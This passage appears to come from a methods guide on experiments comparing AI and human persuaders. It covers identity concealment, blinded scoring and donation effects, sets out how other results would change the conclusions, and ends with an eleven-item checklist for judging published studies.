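The last column also shows that the concealment was imperfect. Among recipients given the same label, those whose partner really was an AI were 16 percentage points more likely to say "AI" (the average of 12 and 20). If believing the partner is an AI reduces its effect by about 1.7 points, this recognition reduced the AI's lead by only 0.16 × 1.7 = 0.3 points, so it can't explain the author effect.

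The AI led by 3.6 points (1.5 to 5.7) in the blinded scores of the written answers, close to its lead in recipients' own ratings. A month later it led by 1.5 points (−0.8 to 3.8), so the researchers can't tell whether any of the lead lasted.

People who talked to the AI gave 3.0 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser (−1.5 to 7.5). Before calling this a failure to change behaviour, the researchers should ask how large a change they could have expected. The AI's lead in ratings was 4.4 / 20 = 0.22 standard deviations. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the standard deviation of donations was about 43 pence, judging from the interval they report. An effect of 0.22 standard deviations on donations would therefore be about 9.5 pence, which is above the 7.5 pence upper limit in this study. Measured in standard deviations, the AI's lead was smaller in donations than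 in ratings, though it may not have been zero.

### Other results and what they would mean

Different data from the same design would have supported different conclusions.

| Result | Verdict it permits |
|---|---|
| Ratings shift in every arm, and in the control arm by about as much | The study has not shown persuasion. Drift, regression to the mean or a wish to please could explain the shift. |
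| No label effect, and recipients believed the labels | The label makes little difference if the 90% interval lies within the margin. Otherwise the question is open. |
| No label effect, and recipients disbelieved the labels | Showing this label changes little. The study can't say whether the believed source matters. |
| The AI's lead vanishes when length and speed are matched | The lead depended on writing more, writing faster or something that came with them, such as more claims. The AI may still win in ordinary use, where nothing limits it. |
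| Ratings move but behaviour does not | People report a different attitude. If the interval for behaviour is wide, the study can't say whether they act on it. If it is narrow, the attitude may be weak, unrelated to that action or partly a demand effect. |
| Blinded and unblinded scorers disagree | The blinded scores are the result. The gap estimates the unblinded scorers' bias, and an effect that only they find is not evidence of persuasion. |

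The verdict in the third row also applies to labels that tell recipients what they already know, as in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

Two of these results can occur together. If the control arm had shifted by 6 points instead of 1, the author effect would still be 4.4 points, but the AI would only have beaten trained canvassers who persuaded hardly anyone.

### A checklist for judging a published study

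1. Did chance alone decide each recipient's arm, including when human partners were scarce?
2. What did the control group do, and how far did its ratings move?
3. Does the report state what recipients, persuaders, scorers and analysts each knew, or does it only say "double-blind"?
4. Did the researchers ask who recipients thought the persuader was, before revealing it, and do they give the answers for each arm?
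5. If the study compares an AI with humans, how long were their messages, how quickly did they arrive, and did the labels differ too?
6. How many human persuaders took part, and does the analysis allow for differences between them?
7. If the report claims "no effect", does the interval lie within a margin that the researchers set beforehand?
8. If it claims that a label works better for one kind of persuader, was the sample large enough to test an interaction?
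9. How many people left or were excluded in each arm, and did the same rules apply to all of them?
10. Did anything other than a rating change, and was anything left weeks later?
11. Do the main comparison, the outcome and the exclusions match a plan registered before the data came in?
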